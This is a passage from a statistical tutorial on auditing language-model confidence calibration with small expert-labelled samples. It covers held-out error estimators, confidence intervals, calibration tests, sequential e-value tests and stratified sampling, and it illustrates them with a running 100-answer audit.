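The same fits serve for both errors, since only the third step differs.

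The lower bound holds because the auditor fits the function to four folds and tests it on the fifth, whose verdicts have no influence on the fit. A held-out answer at confidence $c$ therefore contributes, on average, $|c-a(c)|$ if the fitted value is on the same side of $c$ as $a(c)$, $-|c-a(c)|$ if it is on the opposite side, and zero if it equals $c$. None of these exceeds $|c-a(c)|$. This is true for every function the first four folds could have produced, so it is also true on average over all of them, whatever the shape of the true curve or the quality of the fit.

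The lower bound on $E_1$ requires a recalibration function that uses only the confidence. Suppose the function also used the question's topic, and the model was overconfident in law and underconfident in chemistry by the same amount at every confidence. With equal numbers of questions in each subject, $E_1$ would be zero, but the function could learn the direction of the error in each subject and produce a large positive estimate. That estimate would be a lower bound on a stricter kind of calibration error, not on $E_1$.

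The bound also holds only on average. If every fit correctly showed overconfidence in the running example's pool, the estimate would average exactly the true error of 0.0625, but it would still exceed 0.0625 in nearly half of all audits. About one audit in eight would have 75 or fewer correct answers and give an estimate of at least 0.11. A held-out estimate of 0.06 therefore doesn't prove that the error is at least 0.06.

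This estimate can also be negative. As with the debiased estimate, the auditor should set only a negative final result to zero, and even then the result may no longer be a lower bound.

### Five folds of the running audit

We divide the 100 answers into five folds, each with 12 answers from group A, 5 from B and 3 from C. If every fit finds overconfidence in all three groups, each answer contributes $c_i - y_i$. These residuals add up to 6.0, so the estimate equals the observed overall gap of 0.06.

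Now suppose the recalibration function is the observed accuracy of each group, and one fold happens to contain three of group A's five wrong answers. The other four folds then have 46 correct answers out of 48 in that group, an accuracy of 0.958. This is above the stated 0.95, so the group appears underconfident and the function reverses the sign of the 12 held-out residuals. Nine of the 12 answers are correct, so their residuals sum to $11.4 - 9 = 2.4$. Subtracting 2.4 instead of adding it lowers the total from 6.0 to 1.2, and the estimate from 0.06 to 0.012.

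The damage is large because the same chance imbalance between folds caused both the wrong sign and the large residual. When one fold gets more than its share of wrong answers, the other folds get too few, so the model looks underconfident on them.

Such accidents are common. About a quarter of random splits put at least three of group A's wrong answers in one fold, and the small groups B and C have similar problems. With a separate accuracy for each group, only about 42% of splits give 0.06, and the average over all splits is 0.030, so the reported result would depend as much on the split as on the verdicts. A logistic fit with its slope fixed at 1 gives all three groups the same sign and returns 0.06 in about 99% of splits.

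Averaging the estimate over many random splits preserves the lower bound and removes most of the luck of the split. Leaving out one answer at a time removes all of it, and here gives an estimate of 0.06 with either function. But leave-one-out can give poor estimates when a group's accuracy is close to its confidence. Suppose two more answers in group A had been correct, making its observed accuracy exactly 0.95. Leaving out a correct answer would push the accuracy of the rest just below 0.95, and leaving out a wrong one would push it just above. Every held-out answer in the group would then get the wrong sign for its own verdict. The estimate would be −0.017 with separate group accuracies and 0.04 with the logistic fit.

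### Separating overconfidence from underconfidence

The signs also split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence. The overconfidence estimate is the average of $c_i-y_i$ over all answers, with the term set to zero unless the fitted accuracy is below the confidence. The underconfidence estimate is the average of $y_i-c_i$ over all answers, with the term set to zero unless the fitted accuracy is above the confidence. The two estimates add up to the estimate of $E_1$, and on average neither exceeds the part of the error it estimates.

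In the running audit, the parts are 0.06 and 0 when all the signs are right. With the bad fold above, they are 0.036 and −0.024. True underconfidence can't be negative, so a clearly negative part is evidence that some fits have the wrong direction. The difference between the parts is still 0.06, because it equals the observed overall gap unless a fitted value exactly matches a stated confidence.

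Berta and colleagues tested the split on artificial data with a known calibration curve. When the model was overconfident on some predictions and underconfident on others, the estimated parts were 0.062 and 0.063, and the true total was 0.128. They define overconfidence as a probability too far from 0.5. An answer with confidence 0.3 and accuracy 0.2 is underconfident by that definition, but an auditor asking whether the model overrates its own answers would call it overconfident. The two definitions agree for confidences above 0.5.

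### The 2026 benchmark

To compare estimators, Berta and colleagues needed realistic classifiers with a known calibration error. They used eight kinds of classifier on each of 22 two-class tabular datasets, for a total of 176 classifiers. For each one, a separate machine-learning model estimated the calibration curve from at least 8,000 labelled predictions. They then treated this curve as the truth and drew new labels from it three times, keeping the classifier's real confidences.

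The comparison covered 17 estimators, two of which apply to only one of the two errors. Eight were versions of V-ECE with different recalibration functions. The default version starts with temperature scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number, and then corrects the result with a collection of small decision trees.

For the absolute error, the most accurate estimator was V-ECE with beta calibration, a logistic fit with three parameters. Its lead over the default version was small but statistically significant. The winner for the squared error is less clear, because the paper's main text and its appendix table disagree. According to the text, the default version of V-ECE won and was significantly better than the debiased binned estimate. In the table, the debiased estimate has the lowest average error, though its lead over the default version isn't significant. Other figures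 differ as well:

| Result | Main text | Appendix table |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error: V-ECE versions above the truth | 13–34% of draws | 6–27% of draws |
| Absolute error: most in-sample methods above the truth | 69–98% | 72–98% |
| Median share of absolute error recovered, default V-ECE | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Median share of squared error recovered, default V-ECE | 0.37 | 0.48 |

In both sets of figures, held-out estimates usually fall below the true error, while in-sample estimates, which use the same verdicts for fitting and evaluation, usually fall above it. The held-out method also recovers much more of the absolute error than of the squared error, as the theory predicts, because recovering the squared error requires an accurate curve and recovering the absolute error requires only correct signs.

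Even with samples this large, 83 of the 528 default estimates of absolute error and 189 of those of squared error were negative before the researchers set them to zero. Many of the classifiers were well calibrated, so there was little error to find.

The held-out method, default V-ECE, ranked the eight classifiers on each dataset by absolute error less accurately than smooth ECE and an in-sample isotonic estimate did. An upward bias that all the models share doesn't change their order.

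### Which function to fit with 50 or 100 audits

The benchmark's two-class samples held between 947 and 9,632 labels. Across the full benchmark, which also covered problems with more classes, samples ranged from 915 to 10,177 labels. The benchmark doesn't show how the method performs with 50 or 100 audits, or on language models that repeat a few round confidence values. The case for a simple recalibration function in such audits is inferred from calculations for the running pool and from experiments with somewhat different aims.

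With 100 audits in five folds, a logistic fit with one or two parameters would give an average estimate of about 0.05 for the running pool, where the true $E_1$ is 0.0625. Using a separate accuracy for each group instead would give about 0.04. With 50 audits, the logistic fits would still average between 0.04 and 0.05, but the group accuracies would give only about 0.025. Each group accuracy would then be computed from so few verdicts that it would often fall on the wrong side of the group's confidence, especially in group C.

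With 100 audits, the bound on the squared error is almost useless. The true value is 0.0044, but even with leave-one-out, which leaves the most verdicts for fitting, the estimate would average about 0.001 with the one-parameter fit and −0.001 with separate group accuracies. The debiased binned estimate is also noisy, but it averages the right value, so it is the better choice for the squared error here.

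Ferrer and Ramos ran the closest small-sample experiment, using 400 artificial predictions. Cross-validated binning overfitted and made some of the probabilities worse, which gave a negative calibration loss. A logistic-type function with few parameters gave similar, sensible results whether or not they fitted it to held-out data. Ferrer and Ramos acknowledge that this comparison favours the simple function, because they created the miscalibration in a form that the function could undo exactly.

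*Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses as few as 20 labels, but it combines them with many model scores to estimate an average outcome. Leave-one-out fitting improved the accuracy of linear recalibration by at most 2%, and it improved isotonic recalibration in only one of 14 settings. These results indirectly support the view that held-out fitting works better with simple functions when labels are scarce.

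A function can also be too simple. A logistic fit with its slope fixed at 1 can only adjust every confidence in the same direction. For the earlier model that is overconfident by 0.3 on half its answers and underconfident by 0.3 on the rest, the held-out estimate would therefore average zero. Fitting the slope as well allows adjustments in both directions, and the estimate would then average close to 0.30. Adding the slope does almost no harm in the running pool, so a fit with both intercept and slope is a reasonable default for 50 to 100 audits. Temperature scaling, which has a slope but no intercept, is riskier. In another experiment by Ferrer and Ramos, it missed much of the miscalibration in a classifier that used the wrong frequency for each class.

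Two parameters still can't represent every curve. Logistic recalibration entirely misses the miscalibration in the earlier pool, so the signs there are random and the held-out estimate would average about zero. A low estimate may therefore mean either that the model is well calibrated or only that the chosen function can't represent its miscalibration.

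## Confidence intervals and tests for small audits

A different random draw of 100 answers from the same pool would have changed every estimate so far. A confidence interval gives the range of true values that remain plausible after the audit. ("Confidence" here is the statistical term, not the model's stated confidence.) Reliable intervals are easy to compute for the accuracy within one range of stated confidence, but much harder for the total calibration error, because its estimator behaves differently depending on how well calibrated the model is.

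### One confidence range

In group A, the expert found 55 of 60 answers correct, an observed accuracy $\hat p$ of 0.917. The textbook 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 estimated standard errors:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The Wald interval assumes that the observed accuracy $\hat p$ is roughly normal and uses $\hat p$ to estimate the standard error. If every audited answer is correct, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 1, even though the audit hasn't proved that the model never errs.

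The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error from each candidate accuracy $a$ instead. It contains every $a$ that satisfies $|\hat p - a| \le z\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. Solving for $a$ gives the limits

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, uses binomial probabilities without approximation. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which 55 or more correct answers would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which 55 or fewer would. Its coverage is never below 95% and is usually higher.

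A third option, the Bayesian interval, treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the audit. After $S$ correct answers out of $n$, the updated distribution of the accuracy is $\mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\,1+n-S)$, which is $\mathrm{Beta}(56, 6)$ for group A. The interval runs from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of this distribution.

| Method | 95% interval for group A | Coverage with 30 audits at a true accuracy of 0.95 |
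|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.847 to 0.987 | 78% |
| Wilson | 0.819 to 0.964 | 94% |
| Beta posterior | 0.819 to 0.963 | 94% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.816 to 0.972 | 98% |

All four intervals contain the stated confidence of 0.95, so 60 verdicts are too few to show that the model is overconfident in this group. The choice of method matters (last column) because, with 30 audits at an accuracy of 0.95, all the answers are correct 21% of the time, and the normal interval then shrinks to the single point 1 and excludes the true value.

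In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against the normal approximation for test sets with fewer than a few hundred items. They drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated thousands of small test sets, and counted how often each interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed verdicts, also contained it too rarely. They recommend the Wilson or Beta interval and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. They don't name a sample size above which the normal approximation is safe, because that depends on the problem.

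The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all accuracies, and the approximation is much worse near 1, where a good model's confident answers lie. The Wilson or Beta interval is a sensible default, and Clopper–Pearson is better when the auditor must guarantee coverage.

Suppose the expert checks 30 answers to which a model gave a confidence of 0.99 and finds all 30 correct. The one-sided 95% lower limit on its accuracy is the value $a$ for which $a^{30} = 0.05$, or about 0.905. A model that is wrong nearly one time in ten would still get all 30 right 5% of the time. If every answer checked were correct, it would take 59 answers to raise the limit to 0.95 and 299 to raise it to 0.99.

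The Beta distribution also gives probabilities for the accuracy itself, but these depend on the starting assumption. For group A, the verdicts slightly lowered the probability that the true accuracy is below 0.95, from 95% to about 92%. It started at 95% because the starting assumption treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and 95% of them lie below 0.95. The 92% is therefore not strong evidence of overconfidence, even though it is high.

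### Several ranges at once

If an auditor computes a separate 95% interval for each of ten ranges, the chance that all ten contain their true accuracies is about 60%. Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that this chance is at least 95%. The simplest way to get them is to divide the permitted 5% error rate by the number of ranges. In the running audit, each of the three groups then gets a 98.3% interval.

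| Group | Confidence | Observed accuracy | Separate 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.917 | 0.816 to 0.972 | 0.792 to 0.979 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.680 | 0.465 to 0.851 | 0.422 to 0.877 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.533 | 0.266 to 0.787 | 0.222 to 0.826 |

These intervals are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which assume that every answer within a group was equally likely to be selected. Weighted selection needs different intervals. Making the Clopper–Pearson intervals simultaneous widens them only moderately, far less than the small number of audits in B and C does.

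When confidences rarely repeat, an auditor may want upper and lower limits for the whole calibration curve. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (2022) derives these limits by assuming that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Accuracy at confidence 0.90 is then at least as high as the average accuracy of any block of answers with confidence at or below 0.90. A lower limit for that block is therefore a lower limit at 0.90, and blocks at or above 0.90 give upper limits in the same way. The method computes Clopper–Pearson limits for every possible block and keeps the tightest ones at each confidence.

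Checking every block makes the limits much looser in a small audit. A hundred distinct confidences form 5,050 blocks with two limits each, so each limit may fail with a probability of only about 0.000005. A block of 30 correct answers out of 30 then has a lower limit of 0.67 instead of 0.905. The paper suggests using fewer blocks to save computation, which would also give each limit a larger share of the error rate.

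Reliability diagrams sometimes show consistency bars instead of confidence intervals. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) traces these bars to a 2007 paper by Bröcker and Smith. Unlike a confidence interval, which gives the true accuracies that could plausibly have produced the observed accuracy, a consistency bar gives the observed accuracies that a perfectly calibrated model could plausibly produce. It is therefore drawn around the diagonal rather than around the observed accuracy. To compute the bar, a program resamples the confidences, marks each answer correct with a probability equal to its confidence, and repeats this many times. The bar covers the middle 95% of the simulated accuracies.

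In the running audit, with the group sizes held fixed, the bars run from 0.88 to 1 for A, from 0.64 to 0.96 for B and from 0.33 to 0.87 for C. All three observed accuracies lie inside their bars. With ten bars, a perfectly calibrated model would have about a 40% chance of at least one observed accuracy falling outside its bar, so a single marker outside its bar is weak evidence of miscalibration.

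### The overall confidence gap

The overall gap $G$ pools all the verdicts, so its interval is narrower. The standard error of the estimated gap comes only from the groups' observed accuracies:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat G) = \sqrt{\sum_g \Bigl(\frac{N_g}{N}\Bigr)^2\,\frac{\bar y_g(1-\bar y_g)}{n_g-1}}.$$

For the running audit, this gives a standard error of 0.038. The estimated gap is 0.06, so the 95% interval runs from −0.014 to 0.134, which includes both zero and an overconfidence of 13 points. The normal approximation is better here than in a single group because the expert found a reasonable number of both right and wrong answers. As a check, subtracting the Wilson interval for 80 correct answers out of 100 from the mean confidence of 0.86 gives −0.007 to 0.149.

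Because $|G|$ never exceeds $E_1$, a positive lower limit for the gap is also a lower limit for the absolute calibration error. This audit doesn't give a positive lower limit, although the true gap is 0.0625. With 100 audited items from this pool, the interval would exclude zero only about 38% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 290 items.

An interval for $G$ gives no upper limit on $E_1$, because underconfidence may cancel some of the error in $G$. When a model uses only a few confidence values, an auditor can get a valid upper limit from the simultaneous intervals. The interval for group A allows accuracies as far from 0.95 as 0.792, a distance of 0.158. The largest distance is 0.378 in both B and C. The average of these distances, weighted by group size, is 0.25, so the 95% interval for $E_1$ runs from 0 to 0.25. It is wide partly because it allows all three accuracies to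 be at their worst limits at once.

### Why the total error needs its own interval

The usual recipe of an estimate plus or minus some multiple of its standard error fails for the total error near perfect calibration. Suppose a single confidence range has true gap $\theta$ and observed gap $\theta + e$, where the chance error $e$ is typically of size $1/\sqrt n$. The squared gap is

$$(\theta + e)^2 = \theta^2 + 2\theta e + e^2.$$

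If $\theta$ is not zero, the middle term dominates the noise in a large sample. It is roughly normally distributed and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. If $\theta$ is zero, only $e^2$ remains, which shrinks like $1/n$ and can't be negative. The estimate's distribution therefore has a different spread and shape in the two cases, and the auditor doesn't know which applies.

In the running pool, increasing the number of audits from 400 to 1,600 would roughly halve the standard deviation of the debiased squared estimate, from about 0.0030 to 0.0014. For a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences, the standard deviation would fall by a factor of about four, from 0.0010 to 0.00026.

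A bootstrap interval needs no formula for the standard error, but the resampled estimates used to build it are too high on average. The auditor draws 100 verdicts with replacement from the 100 observed ones, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The estimates are too high because resampling adds a second round of chance error to the observed gaps, as the simulated correction for the absolute error also does.

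Debiasing doesn't prevent this, because a bootstrap sample contains several copies of some answers, and multiplying the residuals of two copies brings back the self-products that the debiased estimate is meant to leave out. If the auditor resamples within groups, the debiased estimates from the bootstrap samples average exactly the uncorrected plug-in value. For the running audit, they would average 0.0049, while the original sample's debiased estimate is −0.0008.

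### An interval for the L2 error

In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) construct an interval that allows for both kinds of behaviour. Their method also applies to a classifier's top few probabilities, but an audit with one confidence per answer needs only the simplest version.

1. Divide the range of possible confidences into bins of equal width $w$.
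2. Compute the debiased squared error $T$ from pairs of answers in the same bin, and skip bins with fewer than two.
3. Compute one measure of noise for a miscalibrated model and another for a perfectly calibrated one.
4. Replace $T$ by zero if it is negative, and use the first measure of noise to form an interval that can't extend below zero.
5. Use the second measure to decide whether the interval should include zero itself.
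6. Take the square root of both limits to get an interval for $E_2$.

The noise of a miscalibrated model depends on the observed gap $g_b$ in each bin and the variance $s_b^2$ of the residuals there:

$$\hat\sigma_1^2 = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} g_b^4 - \Bigl(\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} g_b^2\Bigr)^2 + 4\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} g_b^2 s_b^2.$$

The first two terms measure how much the squared gap varies between answers. The last term comes from $2\theta e$, twice the product of the true gap and the chance error. The standard error of $T$ is then $\hat\sigma_1/\sqrt n$.

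For a perfectly calibrated model, the noise requires no verdicts at all:

$$\sigma_0^2 = 2\int z^2(1-z)^2\,dz,$$

where the integral covers the range of possible confidences. In that case $T$ has a standard deviation of about $\sigma_0/(n\sqrt w)$. The distribution of the confidences drops out because, as with the inflation of the plug-in estimate, a bin's contribution depends on its outcome variance and not on how many answers it holds.

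Suppose an audit of 100 answers, with confidences spread between 0.5 and 1 and bins of width 0.05, gives $T = 0.020$ and $\hat\sigma_1 = 0.11$. The standard error is 0.011, so an ordinary 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors, or 0.018, in each direction. Sun and colleagues use this interval only if its lower limit is at least half of $T$, which is 0.010 here. The lower limit is 0.002, so the interval does not meet their condition.

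The method then recalculates the lower limit with the one-sided multiplier, 1.28, which gives 0.0059. It uses the smaller of this value and $T/2$, so the lower limit is 0.0059. The upper limit stays at 0.038. The smaller multiplier makes sense near zero, where the estimate cannot fall far below the true value.

The last step compares $T$ with $1.28\,\sigma_0/(n\sqrt w)$, which is about 0.0105 here. If the model were perfectly calibrated, $T$ would exceed that value only about 10% of the time. Since $T$ is larger, the 90% interval for $E_2$ excludes zero and runs from 0.077 to 0.195. If $T had been 0.010, the method would have added zero to the interval.

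### Evidence from 100 labels

Sun and colleagues tested the method on simulated audits of 100 labelled predictions, with a nominal coverage of 90% and 1,000 datasets for each degree of miscalibration. The three settings were two classes with evenly spread probabilities, two classes with skewed probabilities, and the top two probabilities of a ten-class problem.

Their intervals had valid coverage in all three settings. The bootstrap's coverage fell well below 90% when calibration error was small. Two other general methods, one based on small subsamples and one on splitting the data, had adequate coverage but much wider intervals. The pattern was the same with 1,000 labels. The number of bins had little effect, except that coverage was too low with ten bins in the setting with skewed probabilities.

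The choice of interval can change a conclusion. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and demographic data, the estimated L2 error was 4.52%. The bootstrap interval ran from 2.97% to 11.30%, while Sun and colleagues' interval ran from 0 to 8.27%. The bootstrap interval extends 1.6 points below the estimate and 6.8 above it, as expected if resampling had added a second round of noise. This model's true calibration error is unknown, so the example can't show which interval is right. The case against the bootstrap rests on the simulations. Sun and colleagues write that their interval suggests the model is well calibrated. That is too strong, because an error of 8% is as compatible with their interval as an error of zero.

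They also applied the method to four language models that stated their confidence on 100 multiple-choice questions about business ethics. With 20 bins, the ordinary binned ECE was 37.26% for Llama-2-7b-chat, 13.92% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9.02% for Qwen-3-8B and 7.20% for Qwen-3-14B. Only Llama-2-7b-chat was significantly miscalibrated. This experiment is the closest match to a small expert audit, and it supports the warning that a binned ECE of 7% or 9% from 100 labels may be noise. The conclusion is less secure for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because the method makes assumptions that stated confidences often violate.

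### When confidences cluster

The theory behind the interval assumes that the calibration curve has no jumps and that confidences fill the whole range of possible values. As the sample grows, the number of bins and the number of answers in every bin must keep growing, while the fullest bin's share of the answers must shrink towards zero.

A model that repeats a few round numbers violates these conditions. In the running pool, 60% of the answers have confidence 0.95, so however narrow the bins become, one will hold at least 60% of the answers and most others will stay empty. The skewed setting in the simulations only partly addresses this problem, because its probabilities were concentrated near the ends of the range but almost never repeated.

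The first practical problem is that the interval includes zero too often. The formula for a perfectly calibrated model counts noise from every bin in the range, including empty ones. With bins of width 0.05 between 0.5 and 1, it gives $T$ a standard deviation of 0.0082 for 100 audits, while the correct value for the running example's three confidences is 0.0043. Narrower bins would raise the formula's value further, even though the three groups, and therefore $T$, would stay the same.

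This could explain the result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If its confidences filled all 20 bins, a binned ECE of 13.92% would be close to the noise floor. If most of its answers had one of three confidence values, the floor would be roughly 5% to 7%, and chance would be a poor explanation for the result.

The upper limit, by contrast, can be too low, because $\hat\sigma_1$ depends on the observed gaps. Suppose the expert had found 57 correct answers in group A, 20 in B and 9 in C. Observed accuracy would then equal stated confidence in every group, $\hat\sigma_1$ would be zero, and the interval would contain only zero. A hundred verdicts can't establish perfect calibration, so the interval fails here just as the normal interval does when it collapses after 30 correct answers out of 30. With one more wrong answer in group A, the 90% interval for $E_2$ would still reach only 0.033, half of the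 running pool's true value. When confidences are spread over many bins, chance gaps in some of them keep the interval from collapsing.

For the actual running audit, the calculation gives a 90% interval of 0 to 0.10 for $E_2$, which contains the true value of 0.066, but the method has no guarantee for such a pool. When a model uses only a few confidence values, the simultaneous intervals are valid, though their limits for $E_1$ are wider, at 0 and 0.25. The interval of Sun and colleagues is a good choice for 100 or more answers with well-spread confidences.

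### Testing for perfect calibration

An auditor may only want to know whether chance alone could explain the observed miscalibration. To test this, the auditor assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated (the null hypothesis) and calculates the p-value, which is the probability that such a model would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention, auditors reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05.

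Simulation gives a p-value for any measure of calibration error. A program keeps the audited confidences, marks each answer correct with a probability equal to its confidence, and computes the measure. Repeating this thousands of times shows how the measure varies for a perfectly calibrated model. For the running audit, we can calculate this distribution exactly. A perfectly calibrated model would have a binned ECE of 0.06 or more in 27% of audits, and the ECE would have to reach 0.09 for us to reject perfect calibration at the 5% level.

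The classical Hosmer–Lemeshow test compares the numbers of right and wrong answers in each group with the numbers that the stated confidences predict. It squares each difference, divides by the predicted number, and adds the results. In group A, the confidences predict 57 right and 3 wrong answers, and the expert found 55 and 5, so the group contributes $4/57 + 4/3 = 1.40$. The total for all three groups is 3.93, and a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom again gives a p-value of 0.27.

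The Hosmer-Lemeshow test depends on the choice of bins as much as binned ECE does. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) applied it to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, using 80 reasonable ways of binning. For a single set of predictions, the p-values ranged from 0 to 0.91, so someone who chose the bins afterwards could have either rejected calibration or failed to reject it. When a model predicts only a few distinct values, using one bin per value removes this choice.

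T-Cal computes a debiased squared error with 2, 4, 8 and more bins and rejects calibration if any of the results is too large, so the auditor doesn't have to choose one number of bins. It keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by dividing that rate among the tests. Lee and colleagues recommend finding the critical values by simulation, because their theoretical ones are too cautious. They also prove that no test can reliably detect miscalibration if the calibration curve may be arbitrarily jagged, and that for smoother curves T-Cal's smallest detectable error shrinks as fast as possible as the sample grows. If the curve's slope has a limit, ten times as many answers make that error about 2.5 times smaller.

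Debiasing is important for such a test because a miscalibrated model can have a lower uncorrected squared error, on average, than a perfectly calibrated one. Lee and colleagues construct an example in which the model's true accuracies lie further from 0.5 than its stated probabilities, so its outcomes vary less. With many bins, the reduced noise lowers the uncorrected error by more than the miscalibration raises it.

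T-Cal's experiments with artificial data used between 2,000 and 10,000 observations. For 100 audits, its formula would require about a dozen tests with up to several thousand bins, most of which would contain fewer than two answers. T-Cal also assumes that confidences rarely repeat, and Lee and colleagues refer users of discrete confidences to classical tests. For a small audit, it is more practical to choose one statistic in advance and simulate its null distribution.

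The choice of statistic affects what a test can detect. In the running audit, the count of correct answers gives stronger evidence of miscalibration than the ECE. The stated confidences predict 86 correct answers, and a perfectly calibrated model would miss that number by six or more, in either direction, about 9% of the time. The count is more sensitive here because the model looks overconfident in every group. It would not detect miscalibration in a model whose overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out.

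### What a failed rejection leaves open

Roelofs and colleagues measured how often a test misses real miscalibration. They simulated models with evenly spread confidences $c$ and true accuracies of $c^d$, and varied $d$ to change the L2 error. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test reliably detected only errors above 10% when it had fewer than 500 samples. Detecting a 2% error took more than 10,000 samples. The monotone sweep missed miscalibration less often than the usual equal-width ECE, but these limits applied to both.

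An audit of 100 answers may well miss a 10% error in a model's stated probabilities, even though an error that large would matter to many users. But all the simulated models with $d$ above 1 are overconfident throughout, so a test of the overall gap would suit them better. By a normal approximation, it would detect a 10% error 95% of the time with about 250 audits, and a 2% error with about 6,400. These numbers are still large, and the gain depends on the errors all being in the same direction.

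A test that doesn't reject calibration shows only that the audit found no clear evidence of miscalibration. In the running pool, the model is overconfident by 6 points on average, but a 5% test based on the number of correct answers would miss this in about half of all audits. Smaller audits are more likely to miss miscalibration, so treating a failure to reject as a pass would reward developers for auditing as little as possible.

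The size of the estimated error can't show whether a model is calibrated either. Lee and colleagues used isotonic regression to recalibrate several classifiers on the image dataset CIFAR-10. Their tests rejected calibration for one with a binned ECE of 0.62% but not for another with 1.13%. Their table labels the second result "accept", although their text says that failing to reject calibration does not mean accepting it. They suggest that users may treat such a model as calibrated until contrary evidence appears. This is reasonable after thousands of labels but not after 100, because a test on so few labels would often miss even bad miscalibration.

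To support a claim of good calibration, an auditor has to name a tolerable error and show that the whole interval lies within it. The running audit's 95% interval for the gap reaches 0.134, so it can't support a tolerance of 0.05. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, the auditor would need about 360 audits for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 0.05 in either direction. Lee and colleagues also extend T-Cal to a null hypothesis under which the error is small instead of zero, but failing to reject that hypothesis still wouldn't show that the error is small.

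### Checking the result as verdicts arrive

Expert verdicts often arrive one at a time, and stopping the audit once the result looks clear invalidates an ordinary test. Each additional test is another chance to get a p-value below 0.05 by luck. For roughly normal data, testing five times at equal intervals raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%, and testing after each of 100 verdicts raises it to about 37%. Without a limit on the number of verdicts, a perfectly calibrated model would eventually fail the test.

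Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) point out in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* that classical calibration tests are valid only if the evaluator fixes the evaluation period in advance. They use e-values, which remain valid whenever the evaluator decides to stop. An e-value is like the winnings of a sceptic who starts with one unit of money and bets against the model's calibration.

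Before each verdict, the sceptic names a rival accuracy $q$ for an answer with confidence $c$. The verdict then multiplies the sceptic's money by

$$\frac{q}{c}\ \text{ if the answer is correct}, \qquad \frac{1-q}{1-c}\ \text{ if it is wrong}.$$

If the model is calibrated, the answer is correct with probability $c$, so the average multiplier is $c\cdot\frac{q}{c} + (1-c)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-c} = 1$, and no strategy can make money on average. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every verdict, reject calibration as soon as the money reaches 20 units, and still have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

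Suppose that, before the running audit, the auditor decides to bet that accuracy is 0.05 below every stated confidence. In group A, each correct answer multiplies the money by $0.90/0.95 = 0.947$, and each wrong one multiplies it by $0.10/0.05 = 2$. Groups B and C use rival accuracies of 0.75 and 0.55. After all 100 verdicts, the money has been multiplied by 3.7, short of the threshold of 20. In this pool the money would typically grow by just under 2% per verdict, so reaching 20 would take about 160 verdicts.

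Unlike a fixed-size test, this one allows the auditor to collect another 60 verdicts because the first 100 were promising. The auditor multiplies the existing product by the new multipliers. But $q$ may depend only on earlier verdicts, and the auditor can't reorder the verdicts afterwards to maximize the product.

Choosing $q$ well is the difficult part. If the rival accuracy $q$ is on the opposite side of $c$ from the true accuracy, the bet loses money on average even though the model is miscalibrated. Henzi and colleagues estimate $q$ by isotonic regression on part of the data, bet on the rest, and average the results over several random splits. In their simulations, a perfectly calibrated model failed the test at most 1% of the time, although the permitted rate was 5%. The test also missed real miscalibration more often than the classical test did. The smallest simulated sample had 1,024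 observations, so these results don't show how well the method works with 100. In a small audit, it is easier to justify a simple $q$ fixed in advance, such as one that assumes slight overconfidence everywhere.

One wrong answer at a stated confidence of exactly 1 makes the multiplier infinite, so the test rejects calibration immediately. This is logically correct, since a confidence of 1 means that an error is impossible. But if "100%" only meant "very sure", the auditor should lower it slightly before the audit, as is done for logistic recalibration.

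Ordinary tests can still work if the auditor plans only a few looks at the data. Testing at the 1% level at each of five planned looks keeps the total error rate at or below 5%. The auditor must then follow that plan, whereas with an e-value the auditor can decide at any point whether to stop or continue.

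## Dividing a fixed number of audits among confidence ranges

So far the running audit has divided its 100 verdicts in proportion to the pool, with 60 in group A, 25 in B and 15 in C. Other ways of dividing the same 100 audits estimate the overall gap slightly more precisely and the squared error considerably more precisely. The division matters most when users rely on a small, highly confident part of the pool.

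### Weighting each range by its share of the pool

Stratified sampling splits the pool into strata, here confidence ranges, and draws a fixed number of answers at random from each. Let $W_g = N_g/N$ be the share of the pool in stratum $g$, and let $S_g$ be the $n_g$ answers audited there. The estimate of the overall gap is

$$\hat G = \sum_g W_g\,\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in S_g}(c_i - y_i).$$

All answers in a stratum are equally likely to be audited, so the average residual of the audited answers is an unbiased estimate of the stratum's average. The weights then combine the strata in the pool's proportions. The overall estimate is therefore unbiased however the audits are divided, provided that every stratum gets at least one and the division doesn't depend on the verdicts.

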